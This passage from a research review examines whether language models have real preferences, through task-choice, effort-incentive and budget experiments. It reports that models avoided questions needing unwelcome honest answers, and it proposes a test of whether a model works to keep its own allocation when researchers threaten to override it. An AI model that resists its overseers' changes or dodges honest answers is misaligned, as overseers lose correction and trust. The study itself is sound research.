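This rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that answered at random would score 50%, but its errors would go equally in both directions. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of comparisons, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%.

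Ties may account for some of this, since some of the pairs had nearly equal expected values. The measure splits ties evenly, so a model that priced both gambles at the same expected value and then always chose the safer one would score 50%, with every disagreement in the usual human direction. To the extent that the models did price the riskier gamble higher, their answers fit neither a stable preference nor consistent use of one formula. They may have used a different procedure for each question.

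### Doing the chosen task

In all of these experiments, the model's choice had no effect on what it did afterward. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues changed this by making 20 models start on the tasks they chose. They consider the design incentive-compatible, an economist's term for a setup in which participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. A participant who chooses a task they dislike still has to do it.

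No textbook formula determines which of two questions to answer. If models had no preferences about their work, their choices should be close to random or depend on irrelevant features such as order. Several models were strongly biased toward one position, but after the researchers corrected for this bias in their estimates, the models still had clear and similar preferences.

The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Nearly all the models also favored what the researchers call leisure questions. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, which mostly produced contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention, and then wrote questions that would call for similar text.

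Models may prefer the leisure questions partly because they are familiar, since the researchers designed them to elicit what models write anyway. The tedium experiment described earlier is less open to this objection because both options involved the same kind of work in different amounts. The gap between tedious and creative tasks also tended to be larger in more capable models, which is hard to explain as a failure to understand the choice.

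Models may identify the task as a possible test, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that this matters less here because the choice has real consequences for the model either way. In one experiment they cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about the cutoff when they chose. The choice does determine what the model writes next, but the experiment is partly meant to test whether alphabetizing a long list of words is a burden to the model, as it would be to a person.

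### Working harder for a preferred outcome

A model can also act on a preference by putting in more effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each of four subject areas. On average, these functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. By the standards of revealed preference, that is very good evidence of an as-if utility function.

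The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated text from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each entry.

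If the rankings reflected a motivation to bring about the preferred outcomes, the entries with those outcomes should have been better. If the models had only been answering questions about which outcome ranks higher, the quality of the entries should not have differed. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
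|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect it. The models' work was worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did respond to some outcomes. But the researchers picked the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them, so the drop may be a trained response to harmful requests.

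The result is strong evidence that these rankings do not work as incentives, but it does not show that the models lack preferences. A professional translator might do equally careful work whatever causes the client supports. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test people, so we don't know how much a preferred charity would improve a human writer's essay.

For budget tasks, this worrying null result matters more than the reassuring findings of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues. The dollars in a budget task are imaginary, like the lives saved by a sponsor, whereas the tasks that models chose and then performed were real. A utility function that predicts nearly all of a model's choices among imaginary outcomes may not influence anything else the model does.

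### Estimating values and mistakes together

A model might also have a preference and fail to act on it because it plans badly or makes errors. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, propose a way to estimate values and mistakes at the same time. They assume that a model playing a game with a partner values outcomes according to

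U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − d|X − Y| + eE,

apart from a constant scale. Here X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's payoff and E is an environmental outcome. The weight m measures concern for money, a is the share of that concern that goes to the partner, d measures dislike of inequality and e measures concern for the environment.

The method allows for a model that sometimes fails to pick the best action. The probability of an action rises with exp(βQ), where Q is the utility the action should lead to and β measures precision. The model chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is very large. Four more parameters allow for discounting future rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous action and occasionally choosing at random. The researchers then estimate which combinations of values and mistakes best explain the choices. For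 example, a low contribution to a shared fund could come from selfishness or from a failure to think about later rounds.

One study tested three open-weight models in three games, which involved contributing to a common good, avoiding a shared loss and managing a limited resource. The models also took 15 choice tests, ten established and five new, which included budget tasks and used a fresh conversation for each separate decision or block of related decisions. A stable preference should produce similar weights in the tests and the games. If the models were treating each setting as a different exercise, the weights could change with the setting.

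All three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the partner's in the choice tests, but almost no weight to the partner's in the games. This gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning doesn't fully explain it.

Estimates from one game were more useful for predicting choices in another. This could be because the games reveal the models' true preferences, or because the models treated each game as a textbook exercise. Game theory courses usually begin with players who maximize their own payoffs, and a model that solved all three games this way would show the same low concern for its partner in each.

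To check the method, the researchers also told models what to value. The estimates broadly followed the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. When models were told to care only about the environment, their average estimated weight on it was 0.98 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the game about managing a resource.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Systematic errors would be a particular problem in budget tasks. If a model made the same mistake in every round, like forgetting the square roots in the earlier example, its choices would be predictable, so the method would probably attribute them to a different set of values. Even a perfect estimate of the weights could not show whether the model holds those values or only assumed them for the task. To find that out, researchers also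 need to vary what is at stake.

### A design for budget tasks

A single budget experiment could combine most of these tests. The model is assigned 100 units of alphabetizing and 100 units of writing crossword clues, with the units matched for length. It has 100 points to spend on removing units, at prices between 1 and 4 points each, and then does the work that remains. To limit the cost, the researchers could have the model do the remaining work in only one round in five, chosen at random, and state this in the prompt.

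A model might care about exemptions, since many models avoid tedious work when they can. For comparison, the same points would buy useless blue and green counters in a second version, and dollars from two equally likely assets in a third. Prices would be the same in all three. Running each version 40 times with reasoning on and 40 times with it off, with 25 rounds per run, would produce 6,000 allocations for each model.

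Each round should run in a fresh context. Otherwise the model could stay consistent by copying its previous split or formula. The researchers should also vary which good comes first and whether the prompt gives prices per unit or units per point. They need models that show the full reasoning trace and let them turn reasoning off, which rules out many commercial systems.

Two coders would classify the traces into the kinds described earlier, without seeing the allocations. They would record any utility function the model states, and whether a judgment about the goods comes before it. The researchers could then calculate the split the function implies and compare it with the model's actual split.

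The last part of the design tests whether the model will work to keep its choice. After each allocation, the researchers would tell the model that they will replace its split with a clearly different one unless it first converts a list of temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The list would range from 5 to 80 items, to find the length at which the model gives up its split. A utility function for counters does not include temperatures, so a model that only solved for the best split has no reason to do extra work to protect it.

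| Part of the test | Result that favors a preference | Result that favors a solved exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions or counters | At equal prices, the model buys more exemptions from one kind of work, but splits the counters evenly | The model uses the same formula for both |
| Order of the goods | The extra points follow the kind of work | The extra points follow the position, or there are none |
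| Reasoning off | The model still favors the same exemptions | The split changes to a default that the formula does not imply |
| Trace | A judgment about the work determines the formula or the split | The model assumes a formula because the prompt does not give one |
| Cost of keeping the split | The model does extra work to keep its exemptions, but not its counters | The model does no extra work, or does as much for counters as for exemptions |

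The consistency score would not distinguish between the two readings, because a model could score 1 under either. No single row of the table would be enough either. A capable model might solve a simple formula without writing anything, so an unchanged split with reasoning off is weak evidence unless the prices make the calculation difficult. Even a model that does extra work to keep its counters may just be following a rule about standing by its answers.

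The researchers could also test whether the model is following a norm by telling it that another AI will do the remaining work. If the model buys the same exemptions and gives up as much to keep them, it may be applying a general rule about sparing others tedious work. If it does so only when the work is its own, a preference is the better explanation.

A model may also answer differently in different versions of the task. For example, it might assume log utility when allocating counters or dollars but consistently spend its budget to avoid alphabetizing. Its allocations of imaginary dollars would then be solutions to an exercise, even though it had preferences about its own work.
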